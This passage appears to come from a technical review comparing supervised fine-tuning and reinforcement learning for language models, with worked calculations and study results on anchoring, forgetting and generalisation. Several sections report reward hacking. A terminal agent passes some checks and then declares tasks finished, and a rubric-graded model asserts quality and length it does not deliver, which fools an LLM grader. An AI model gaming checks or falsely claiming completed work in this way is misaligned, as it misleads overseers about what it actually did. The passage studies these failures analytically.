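The starting point can delay the shortcut's takeover, which matters because real runs stop before they reach the ideal policy. In the softmax model without a penalty, the run that starts with the intended method at 50% and the shortcut at 5% has an average reward of 0.45. The gradient on the intended method is $0.50\times(0.8-0.45)=0.175$, against $0.05\times(1-0.45)\approx 0.028$ for the shortcut. The intended method's lead therefore grows at first, even though the shortcut earns more. The shortcut's gradient becomes the larger one only when the average reward comes close to 0.8, and the shortcut then grows slowly because it has become rare. A short run can preserve the intended method where a much longer one, with the same reward and starting point, would lose it.

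### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that when many policies can solve a new task, RL on a model's own samples tends to reach one that is close to the starting policy in KL divergence, while SFT can end arbitrarily far away. They support this with a theoretical argument and experiments on language and robotic models.

In the example with equal rewards, a policy that used only the intended method would lie at a divergence of $\log(1/0.02)\approx 3.91$ from the base model. One that used only the shortcut would lie at 1.61, and the closest policy that always succeeds, which keeps the 1 to 10 ratio of intended method to shortcut, lies at 1.51. From the SFT checkpoint, the distances are 0.69 for the intended method, 3.00 for the shortcut and 0.60 for the closest successful policy. The policy that uses only the intended method is therefore far from the base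 model but close to the checkpoint. On this account, SFT makes the long move toward the intended method, which RL would be unlikely to make, and RL then makes the short move that remains.

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly study forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports their central finding that the amount of forgetting closely followed the divergence between the trained and initial policies, measured on the new task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This supports one part of the anchoring claim, that RL stays near its start, but does not establish that the nearest solution is the intended one. They also compared RL and SFT as alternatives, not RL runs from different starting points.

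### Rising reward without better results

If anchoring matters in practice, RL without SFT should sometimes earn increasing reward while failing to learn the task. Three results look like this, though none is a clear case.

When Jin and colleagues ran RL on GeneralPoints without SFT, reward rose without success. They call this reward hacking, and they saw it again when RL started from an early SFT checkpoint, so a little SFT did not prevent it.

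In this game, the likely shortcut is to write legal but wrong equations, which earns −1 point, while solving the hand earns 5. Because these scores aren't tied, ideal RL would abandon the shortcut, and a model can get stuck on it only if correct equations are too rare for training to find. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are legal but wrong, and the rest lose 3 points. The average reward is then about −2.79, and the softmax gradient on the legal but wrong answers is 23 times as large as the one on the correct answers.

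On this reading, the model cannot reach the full reward, and partial credit makes it look as if it is progressing. The early-checkpoint result also fits, because SFT taught the model to format its answers well before it taught it to play. By the 30th SFT checkpoint in one of their tests, malformed answers had fallen to about 1% of attempts under the altered rule, but the model solved only about a tenth of the problems.

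Their second result concerns Qwen-2.5-7B after 400 steps of GRPO with no SFT.

| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74.5 | 6.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 33.9 | 15.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 52.0 | 53.1 |

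The model lost a great deal and gained little, but the results do not show that it took a shortcut by earning reward through illegitimate means. Its GPQA score of 15.2% suggests that many answers contained no choice that the grader could read. The questions have four options, so a model that had only forgotten its science should still score about 25% by guessing.

In another of their experiments, the same base model did much better after SFT on worked reasoning followed by DAPO, scoring 72.9 on safety and 33.9 on GPQA. This favours the two-stage route, but the RL algorithm also differed, so SFT may not account for all of the improvement. The damage also seems to conflict with RL's Razor, according to which RL should have caused little forgetting.

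The third result comes from vision-language experiments by Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on problems with diagrams, charts and other images. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on a correct final answer and one-tenth on the required format. The reward rose steadily during training, but accuracy on MathVerse and We-Math, two benchmarks not in the training data, improved at first, levelled off and then declined. When SFT came before GRPO, the model earned less reward in training, but the decline was milder and test accuracy was better.

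Yu and colleagues describe the pure-RL model as hacking its reward. Format can contribute at most 0.1 to the reward, though, so any large rise must come from correct answers to the training problems. A model that overfitted those problems would produce the same curves. Overfitting is still relevant to the anchoring claim, because it also earns reward in a way that does not carry over to new problems. But without examining how the model reached its answers, we cannot tell whether SFT steered RL towards a better method or only slowed the overfitting.

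The benefit was also small for this model. Across four mathematics benchmarks, adding SFT moved the average from 54.2% to 55.2% with GRPO and from 56.0% to 55.9% with DAPO. If SFT protected the model from a shortcut, that protection added about one percentage point under GRPO and nothing under DAPO. The SFT stage also gave the model about 50,000 examples of worked reasoning that were not used in the pure-RL runs.

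### Narrow and diverse demonstrations

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* that the content of the demonstrations matters. A terminal agent is a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on either a narrow set of about 13,600 recorded sessions, mostly from two sources, or a diverse set of about 78,000 from a wider range of sources. They then ran RL in practice environments whose automatic checks the agent could sometimes fool.

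The reward gave partial credit:

$$r=0.5\times(\text{share of checks passed})+0.5\times(1\text{ if all checks passed, otherwise }0)$$

The reward gives partial credit, so an agent that passes eight checks out of ten and stops earns 0.4. After narrow SFT, RL raised the training reward and the score on tasks like those in training, but performance on other benchmarks fell and the agent's outputs became shorter. Yao and colleagues concluded from these results and an inspection of the agent's sessions that it had mainly learned to satisfy some of the checks and then declare the task finished. After diverse SFT, RL with the same partial reward improved performance on the other benchmarks.

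Their explanation is that an agent with a wider range of skills can solve the training tasks and so has less use for a shortcut. This differs from anchoring in the strict sense. Suppose that stopping early reliably earns a reward of 0.4, while carrying on earns 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, where the agent spoils its earlier work or runs out of turns. Carrying on then earns 0.3 on average, so stopping early is the better strategy. If SFT raises the success rate to 60%, carrying on earns 0.6 on average and becomes the better strategy. SFT has then changed which strategy earns more reward, as well as which one the model tries first. This protects against the shortcut better than a head start alone, because it still holds with a weak KL penalty and a long run.

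The diverse dataset was almost six times as large as the narrow one, which complicates the comparison. Yao and colleagues also trained on a random subset of the diverse data that matched the narrow set in size, but only in a separate experiment with cleaner environments. In that experiment, the two starting points scored about the same after SFT, but the diverse one scored much higher after RL. Diversity therefore seems to help RL generalise even when the amount of data is equal. They did not test whether it also reduces reward hacking at equal size, and they claim only that diverse SFT mitigates the problem "to some extent".

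They put more weight on fixing the reward. A review of TMax, a collection of some 15,000 practice environments, found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of them, such as a weak check or a mismatch between the task and its test. They removed the faulty environments, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts. RL on the remaining 3,500 or so produced gains that were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than those from RL on the full collection. Some of that improvement may come from dropping the hardest tasks, but the result is consistent with the calculation for a shortcut that earns more reward than the solution, where correcting the reward helps more than a better starting point can.

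### Demonstrations that lead to a shortcut

The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of anchoring because it trains with the same flawed reward from two different starting points. The model answers open-ended science questions. No fixed rule can verify the answers, so a second model, Qwen3-32B, grades each one against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is flawed because this grader is easy to fool.

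One starting model was trained with SFT on answers from a larger teacher model, which had the rubric and instructions to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. The other was trained with on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the model writes its own answers and learns, at each token, to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher with access to the rubric. Both models were then trained with RL, using the rubric score as the reward.

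During RL from the SFT checkpoint, the model increasingly claimed that its answers were good instead of improving them. When asked to derive a probability distribution in physics, it produced an answer that claimed to present the derivation, be at least 7,000 words long and meet the rubric criteria. The answer contained no derivation, but the grader gave it full marks. An answer to the same question from the OPD-trained model gave explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

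After 600 steps of RL, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers from the SFT start and 1.7% of those from the OPD start. Wang and colleagues then had the flagged answers regraded under instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for mere claims. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the SFT start, but only from 0.894 to 0.889 for the OPD start.

The difference between the runs is good evidence that the starting point influences which strategy RL settles on, although here the SFT-trained model settled on the shortcut. The original scores strengthen this evidence, because the run that mostly gave real answers earned more reward than the run that relied on empty claims. A higher average reward therefore doesn't explain the shortcut. RL apparently kept reinforcing what the SFT-trained model was already doing, and the reward did little to change it. In 41.2%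 of prompt groups, all eight answers already had full marks, so the rubric score could not distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained claims of quality as well as real content, and that SFT taught the model to produce both. RL then amplified the claims, which were easier to produce than real content and which the grader accepted. In the earlier example's terms, the demonstrations made both the shortcut and the intended method more likely.

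In a second run, the teacher's instructions were to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no mention of maximising a score. RL from the resulting SFT model still produced a shortcut, though a different one, in which the model listed what an answer should discuss without discussing it. After 896 steps, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also catch legitimate step-by-step advice, but the fall in the score indicates that most of the problem was real. The instruction to maximise the score therefore cannot be the whole cause of the shortcuts.

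Selecting demonstrations by score did not help much either. In a separate experiment on health questions, the teacher wrote eight answers to each question, and SFT used either the four highest-scoring or the four lowest-scoring answers. The higher-scoring set gave a small advantage at first, but after 300 steps of RL the averages over three runs were similar. Because the grader mistakes claims for content, selecting by its scores is a poor way to remove such claims from the demonstrations.

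Wang and colleagues also tested the models on held-out questions with a different grader, which withheld credit for unsupported claims. SFT followed by RL beat RL alone in six of the seven combinations of model and benchmark. They report the share of flagged answers only for the SFT and OPD starts, so it is unclear whether pure RL would have found the same shortcuts without demonstrations. The results therefore don't show that pure RL is safer. The two runs do show that a starting point can already contain a shortcut, and that RL can then turn an occasional habit into the model's usual way of answering.

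## Why supervised training alone can fail when the task changes

SFT alone can leave a model with a habit that is harmless on the training task but causes errors when the task changes, such as counting every king as 10. The main evidence for this comes from Chu and colleagues, who tested models on altered versions of two tasks.

### Playing cards and street directions

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on GeneralPoints and on V-IRL, a navigation task built from real street views. In V-IRL, the model must follow written directions along a route, choosing the right action at each point. Both tasks have a text version and an image version.

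In GeneralPoints, the rule change gave the face cards new values. In V-IRL, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly right". The images also changed, from black suits to red ones in GeneralPoints and from New York streets to 18 routes in nine cities around the world in V-IRL.

Two copies of the same SFT checkpoint then received equal compute, one for more SFT and the other for RL with PPO. The table gives their OOD scores. For the V-IRL rule change, the score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

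| Change | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation is the most striking result, because the new rule made the routes no harder. In one failed example from the image version, the instruction was to turn right to face northwest, and the model could use only relative directions. It answered "northwest", although the word it needed, "right", was in the instruction.

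Some of the other figures are weaker evidence. The scores for new cities correspond to 3, 2 and 14 of the 18 routes, so SFT lost a single route, while RL gained eleven. In the text card game, RL added only 3.5 points. In separate runs of that game, the gain was 0.48 points with one attempt at each hand and 5.99 with ten.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, SFT did badly on the image version of the card game even under the training rule. Ten further runs with other settings showed no upward trend beyond a 30% success rate. The low out-of-distribution score therefore reflects a failure to learn the task as well as a failure to adapt.

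These results don't support using RL alone, which failed on the text card game. In one example, the model began writing a Python program to search for a formula and ran out of space.

### One demonstration, several correct formulas

Part of the explanation lies in the SFT loss. Take a hand of 2, 3, 4 and king, with the king as 10. The verifier accepts all of these formulas:

$$10\times3-4-2=24,\qquad 10+2\times(3+4)=24,\qquad 3\times(10-4\div2)=24$$

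A demonstration contains only one of the three correct formulas. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated formula a probability of 4% and the other two 3% each, and that wrong answers, treated as one option, have the remaining 90%. In the softmax model from the anchoring calculation, an SFT step changes the score of answer $i$ in proportion to $1-\pi_i$ if it is the demonstration and $-\pi_i$ if it is not. An RL step with a reward $r_i$ of 1 for any correct formula changes that score in proportion to $\pi_i(r_i-J)$, where the average reward $J$ is 0.1.

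| Answer | Probability | SFT step | RL step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10\times3-4-2$ (demonstrated) | 4% | +0.96 | +0.036 |
| $10+2\times(3+4)$ | 3% | −0.03 | +0.027 |
| $3\times(10-4\div2)$ | 3% | −0.03 | +0.027 |
| Wrong answers | 90% | −0.90 | −0.090 |

RL raises all three correct formulas, while SFT lowers two of them exactly as fast, relative to their probability, as it lowers the wrong answers.

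Losing those alternatives could matter when the rule changes. With the king as 13, all three formulas fail, but $13+2\times4+3$ works. A model that still tries several ways of combining the cards is more likely to find this solution than one that uses only a single pattern.

### SFT as a policy gradient

The SFT step on the demonstrated formula is also far larger than the RL step. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, explain the difference by writing the SFT gradient as if the model were sampling its own answers. For a prompt $x$ with demonstration $y^\star$,

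$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ is 1 if the answer matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The equation holds because the model samples the demonstration with probability $\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$, which cancels the denominator in the average and leaves the ordinary SFT gradient, $-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$.

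This has the form of a policy gradient, the basic update in RL. The reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for everything else, including other correct answers. In the card example, the demonstrated formula has a probability of 4%, so its implied reward is 25. An RL step that gave this formula a reward of 1 and everything else 0 would raise the formula's score by $0.04\times0.96=0.0384$. With a reward of 25, the increase is 0.96, which is the SFT step in the table.

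Wu and colleagues argue that this reward produces excessively large gradients when the demonstration is unlikely, and that the model then overfits to rare exact matches. But SFT does not sample, and in the softmax model its step on the demonstrated answer's score cannot exceed 1. The step is large only compared with RL, where a rare success contributes little to the average.

If the model gives the next token of a demonstration a probability $p$, SFT raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.05 for one at 95%. Unlikely tokens therefore supply most of the update. Some of them contain what the model needs to learn, but others reflect an arbitrary choice, such as whether the solver's formula began with 10 or 3.

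Wu and colleagues propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) as a remedy, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. The step becomes $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for a token at 1%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. They compared DFT with SFT by training on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92 across five mathematics benchmarks before training, 18.01 after SFT and 31.58 after DFT. On the harder OlympiadBench, SFT lowered the model's score from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08.

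DFT had a higher average than SFT on all five models tested, which suggests that SFT's weighting of tokens hurts performance. The advantage was small for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which scored 3.24 after SFT and 4.65 after DFT. That model was weak at the mathematics before training, and a method that nearly ignores unlikely tokens is probably a poor way to teach something new.

Flawed solutions in the training data may account for some of DFT's benefit. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on human-written solutions from NuminaMath-1.5, a collection related to the one Wu and colleagues used. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on cleaner solutions to the same problems instead raised it to 40.3%. Since a capable model tends to assign mistakes a low probability, DFT may help partly by giving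 them less weight.

### A pattern with few exceptions

The exact-match reward explains why SFT discards alternatives, but not why a model would ignore a rule stated in its prompt. *RM-R1* comes closer to explaining that with its argument about patterns that fit nearly all the demonstrations. A short calculation shows what this argument depends on.

Suppose a pattern gives the wrong answer on a share $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrations, and that a model following it gives the correct answer on those with probability $\delta$. Abandoning the pattern for the proper rule improves the average SFT loss by

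$$\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

If $\delta=0.01$ and one demonstration in a thousand is an exception, as in the earlier example, the improvement is 0.0046. If one RL prompt in ten is an exception, the gain in expected reward is $0.1\times(1-\delta)=0.099$.

The contrast comes almost entirely from the choice of prompts. If RL used prompts with the same rate of exceptions as the demonstrations, the gain in reward would be only 0.001. The calculation assumes that the verifier marks the pattern's answers wrong and that the model can drop the pattern without losing anything else. RL must also sample a correct answer where the pattern fails before it can reinforce that answer, and at $\delta=0.01$ only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain a correct answer.

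The task in *RM-R1* was to judge which of two answers people preferred. In one source, which made up about 30% of a preference dataset it used, every rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. A model could choose correctly just by looking for the marker. Both the SFT loss and a reward for correct choices would have favoured this shortcut, so *RM-R1* removed the whole source.

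### Varying the prompt and adding reasoning

The card values in GeneralPoints are another pattern without exceptions, because the training rule never changes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* tests whether this explains the failure, using GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a grid. In Sokoban, the models trained with the commands up, down, left and right, but the test prompts renamed them as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

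After SFT on answers without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 92% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none of those with renamed commands. In a second, "fake" test, the prompt gave the new commands but the scorer accepted only the old ones, and the model scored 90%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept answering with the commands from training instead of the new ones in the prompt.

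If an unchanging prompt causes the failure, varying the prompt should help. The researchers replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and defined those words in the prompt. The model then solved 91% of the puzzles with numbered commands. For GeneralPoints, they trained with several different face-card values. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning, with and without varied prompts. The table gives success rates on GeneralPoints for the Llama model.

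| Training | Training rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

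Varied prompts fixed most of the failure when the face cards took a small value, but they raised success only from 0% to 6% on the 11-12-13 rule that Chu and colleagues used. Reasoning alone raised it to 86%. SFT on answers also failed almost every time on hands with numbers from 14 to 19, which require no reinterpretation of the face cards. Much of the difficulty under the 11-12-13 rule therefore seems to be arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, which a model can work through in steps more easily than it can guess.

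In Sokoban, by contrast, varied prompts helped more than reasoning. With numbered commands, the success rate was 43% with reasoning alone, 91% with varied prompts alone and 95% with both. Renaming a command adds no calculation, so there is less for reasoning to help with.

The fixed prompt does not explain every failure either. After SFT on answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 61% of GeneralPoints hands under the training rule and 23% with face cards worth 5, but only 1% on the fake test. Most of its errors under the new rule evidently did not come from faithfully applying the old one.

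Chu and colleagues had tried more varied SFT data, adding examples that contained failed attempts and the verifier's feedback. OOD performance fell as before, and they concluded that SFT itself caused the memorisation. But although the attempts were more varied, the examples still used a single rule for the face cards, so the model had no reason to read the card values from the prompt.

Another possible cause is how far SFT moves a model from its starting point. *Debunk* added penalties for moving away from the base model. In a run on Sokoban, the strongest penalty on weight changes raised Llama's success with numbered commands from 0% to 62%, but lowered its in-distribution score from 92% to 77%. On GeneralPoints, the same penalty cut the in-distribution score from 71% to 15%. Staying close to the base model preserves its ability to follow instructions but limits what it can learn about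 the task.

The results for reasoning do not show that SFT can do without RL, because the demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each task, keeping only its correct answers. The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama trained with RL reached only 43% on Sokoban under the original commands, so that result is a poor measure of what RL can do. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score over the tests, including the altered ones, so a method's reported result may be a temporary peak.

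### Longer training on worked reasoning

A model may also look brittle because its training stopped too early. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a larger model, and tested it on other subjects as well. After one pass through the data, it had improved greatly at mathematics but only slightly on some other tests, and it scored worse on others. When they continued for eight passes, several of the scores that had dipped rose above the base model's.

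They then held the number of training steps at 640 and varied the data.

| Training | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

The first two training runs used the same batch size, so batch size doesn't explain why repeating a small set worked better than seeing a large one once. The last run used batches eight times as large. Ren and colleagues' explanation is that models copy the length of the demonstrations before they learn the reasoning in them. In their runs, answers grew much longer early in training and became shorter again as accuracy recovered.

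Longer training did not always help. Sixteen passes with a doubled learning rate that never decayed lowered scores broadly, even in mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing or got worse on every test after the standard eight passes. Low training loss is also an unreliable sign of success. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave a much lower loss than training on reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, but worse results on reasoning benchmarks.

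One of Ren and colleagues' datasets was as narrow as GeneralPoints, with 20,000 worked examples from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on these examples raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA. SFT on a narrow subject can therefore still generalize if the demonstrations contain methods, such as checking a result or backtracking, that the model can use elsewhere. The base model also has to be capable enough. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker reasoner, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500.

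These tests changed the subject, which is a different challenge from reversing a rule. Nothing in the mathematics data conflicts with a coding problem, but a habit of counting kings as 10 conflicts with the rules of the altered card game. In that game, OOD accuracy peaks early in SFT and then falls, so continuing the same training does not fix the problem.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Comparisons between SFT and RL often give RL more data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics. RL sampled eight answers to each problem, while the ordinary SFT dataset of about 15,000 examples had one correct answer per problem. RL raised the average score on the twelve tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on the ordinary dataset scored lower than RL.

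They then enlarged the SFT data. With about 39,000 examples, matching the number of correct answers that RL had produced for each problem, SFT performed slightly worse than RL. With about 138,000 examples, matching all of RL's rollouts, it performed as well as RL. About 98,000 of these examples had wrong final answers, but the researchers suggest that they still contained useful intermediate steps. The best mixture of sources did better than RL.

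The variety of methods seems to matter as well as the quantity of data. The researchers used another model to label the solutions and identified 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often and solved more questions with them. This fits the card example, where a single demonstration lowers the probability of every other correct formula.

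Some of the original gap may have come from how the answers were formatted. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, compared with 45.7% after RL. The questions have up to ten options, so a model that guessed in a readable format would score about 10%.

The matched datasets also depend on RL. The researchers counted the correct answers during an RL run to decide how many to include, and 90% of the examples in the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL. So SFT can absorb much of what RL finds, but it still needs a source for those answers.

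### How the loss and the data combine

The harm depends on how much the dataset leaves out, so better data can reduce it without any change to the loss. In the card hand example, if the dataset contains the three formulas in equal numbers, the SFT steps on them become about +0.29, +0.30 and +0.30, and only the wrong answers fall.

When each hand comes with only one demonstrated formula, SFT keeps pushing the model toward that formula even after the model can solve every hand. If the model always chooses equally among three correct formulas, an outcome reward gives no further signal, but the SFT loss is still about 1.1. The next SFT step raises the demonstrated formula's score by 0.67 and lowers the score of each of the other two by 0.33.

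The unchanging rule is a fault in the data, but it can't by itself explain why SFT and RL had such different results in Chu and colleagues' experiments, because both trained under the same rule. In text navigation, SFT fell to 1.3% while RL rose to 91.8%. The SFT loss may have caused the difference by continuing to raise the probability of the compass words long after the model had learned to navigate, when RL would have had little left to reinforce. No experiment described here isolates that effect.

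A narrow, structured dataset is prone to both problems. It tends to have one template and one set of rules, so training on it doesn't teach the model to read the rules from the prompt. Its answers often come from a solver that returns a single short solution, without reasoning or alternatives. Because the data is structured, a program can easily improve it by changing the card values, renaming the commands or listing every correct formula for a hand.

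## What reinforcement learning restores after supervised training

When RL improves OOD accuracy after SFT, it may have taught the model something that SFT did not, or undone damage from the later part of SFT. Chu and colleagues' comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because they started RL from only one SFT checkpoint in each experiment. Jin and colleagues started RL from many checkpoints from the same SFT run.

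### One supervised run, many starting points

They trained Llama-3.2-11B on GeneralPoints, then ran PPO from the untuned model and from SFT checkpoints between 90 and 1,600, keeping the same card values. Before and after each RL run, they measured accuracy under the training rule and under the 11-12-13 rule. Each run took about 24 hours on four H100 processors, so they did not repeat the PPO sweep for other models and tasks, but they ran a second sweep on GeneralPoints with Qwen-2.5-7B and GRPO.

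Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 for Llama and 120 for Qwen, while in-distribution accuracy kept rising long after. In the one SFT run on the game for which the paper gives full figures, in-distribution accuracy rose from 24.8% to 76.1% between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, while OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 4.7%.

The loss curves did not show when OOD accuracy would peak. In-distribution test loss kept falling after the peak, while the loss on OOD answers started to rise at about checkpoint 50, well before it. Jin and colleagues explain that OOD loss and accuracy rose together because the model was changing in two ways. It was becoming more likely to list a king as 10, which raised the loss on the correct answer, but it was also getting better at arithmetic, so it found a formula more often when it did list the king as 13.

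RL raised Llama's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when it started from SFT checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, but it slightly lowered in-distribution accuracy. It did not help from earlier or later checkpoints, and it never raised OOD accuracy above the peak reached early in SFT. Jin and colleagues call the decline after that peak OOD forgetting and describe the role of RL as restoration.

### The recovery window

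Llama's in-distribution accuracy in this window was roughly 40% to 80%. The Qwen sweep also has a window, but at lower accuracies. Checkpoints 800 and 1,500 both had 14.10% OOD accuracy before RL, but RL raised the first to 19.67% and lowered the second to 7.69%. OOD accuracy before RL was therefore not enough on its own to predict which checkpoint would benefit.

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints makes the pattern easier to see.

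| Qwen checkpoints where RL began | In-distribution accuracy before RL | Mean OOD accuracy before RL | Mean OOD accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–300 | 20–32% | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| 400–1,100 | 32–57% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| 1,200–1,600 | 61–68% | 15.1% | 9.6% |

The individual scores are noisy. The test contained 234 hands, and the OOD scores correspond to whole numbers of hands: 14.10% is 33, 19.67% is 46 and 7.69% is 18. For a score near 15%, the standard error is

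$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times0.85}{234}}\approx0.023,$$

or about 2.3 percentage points. If the errors before and after RL are independent, the gain from checkpoint 800 is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the loss from checkpoint 1,500 is about 2.2. The sweep as a whole is more convincing, since all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 improved and all five later ones got worse. The harm from starting late is clearer than the benefit from starting in the middle, because the average loss is almost twice the average gain.

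Noise also weakens the claim that RL cannot pass the SFT peak. The peak is the highest of many scores on the same test, so luck probably raised it. Qwen's sixteen OOD scores before RL average 15.5% and vary no more than expected by chance. If all sixteen checkpoints had a true accuracy of 15.5%, the top score would average about 19.6%, and the actual top score was 19.67%. The Qwen sweep gives no clear evidence that SFT caused forgetting, or that there was a real peak that RL failed to exceed. In the other SFT run, the fall from 16.2% to 4.7% is much too large to be chance.

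In the Qwen sweep, eight of the sixteen in-distribution scores after RL equal the score before RL multiplied by 1.025, and none of those eight corresponds to a whole number of hands. These eight do not look like direct measurements, so the in-distribution scores after RL are a poor guide to how RL changed accuracy under the training rule.

Jin and colleagues attribute the window to the balance of rewards. Nearly every attempt fails after too little SFT, while after too much, most attempts succeed and the samples lose their variety. They found that RL worked when the advantages were centred near zero and spread fairly evenly.

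The lower limit fits the useful-group calculation, but the upper limit in the Qwen sweep is harder to explain this way. At checkpoint 1,500, the model solved 61% of hands under the training rule. If that rate applied to every hand, 84% of groups of four, the size Jin and colleagues report for GRPO, would contain both a success and a failure. RL from this checkpoint also raised in-distribution accuracy to 67.5%, which does match a whole number of hands. The model evidently still had a training signal, and training on it made the model better at the old rule and worse at the new one.

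RL could also help by bringing back correct formulas that SFT had suppressed. The reward accepts the same formulas whichever checkpoint RL starts from, so if restoring suppressed formulas explains the recovery, the late checkpoints must already have lost the alternatives that RL would need to sample.

### A wider test

The untuned model cannot play GeneralPoints in the required format, so out-of-distribution accuracy has to rise early in supervised fine-tuning. But a base model may already do well on ordinary benchmarks. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked reasoning from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, and then used DAPO to train it on mathematics problems.

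| Stage | OOD average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Model labelled "OOD-max" | 55.26 | 36.53 |
| After SFT | 51.11 | 37.81 |
| After SFT and RL | 54.64 | 43.24 |

RL recovered about 85% of the OOD loss and improved mathematics by more than five points.

The "OOD-max" model appears to be the untuned base model. Its scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC exactly match the base model's scores in the paper's experiment with GRPO and no SFT. For Qwen 3B, the paper lists "OOD-max" as checkpoint 0. The best OOD model in this test therefore had no fine-tuning, and RL restored ability that the base model already had.

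The 3B model also shows a rough recovery window on four general benchmarks: instruction following, MMLU-Pro, safety and TruthfulQA. RL from SFT checkpoints 600 and 1,400 improved all four scores. From checkpoint 2,400, three scores fell and MMLU-Pro stayed the same. After RL, every score was still below the base model's. Some of these changes are tiny. The MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, so a reported gain of 1.43 points is probably one more correct answer.

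On five other benchmarks, RL usually brought scores back towards those of the best OOD checkpoint without exceeding them. Llama's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 81 at that checkpoint to 62 after SFT, then rose to 69 after RL. Qwen's score for following instructions was an exception, rising from 63 to 67 after SFT and then to 70 after RL.

### Rotations in the weights

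Jin and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in the model's weight matrices. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top$$

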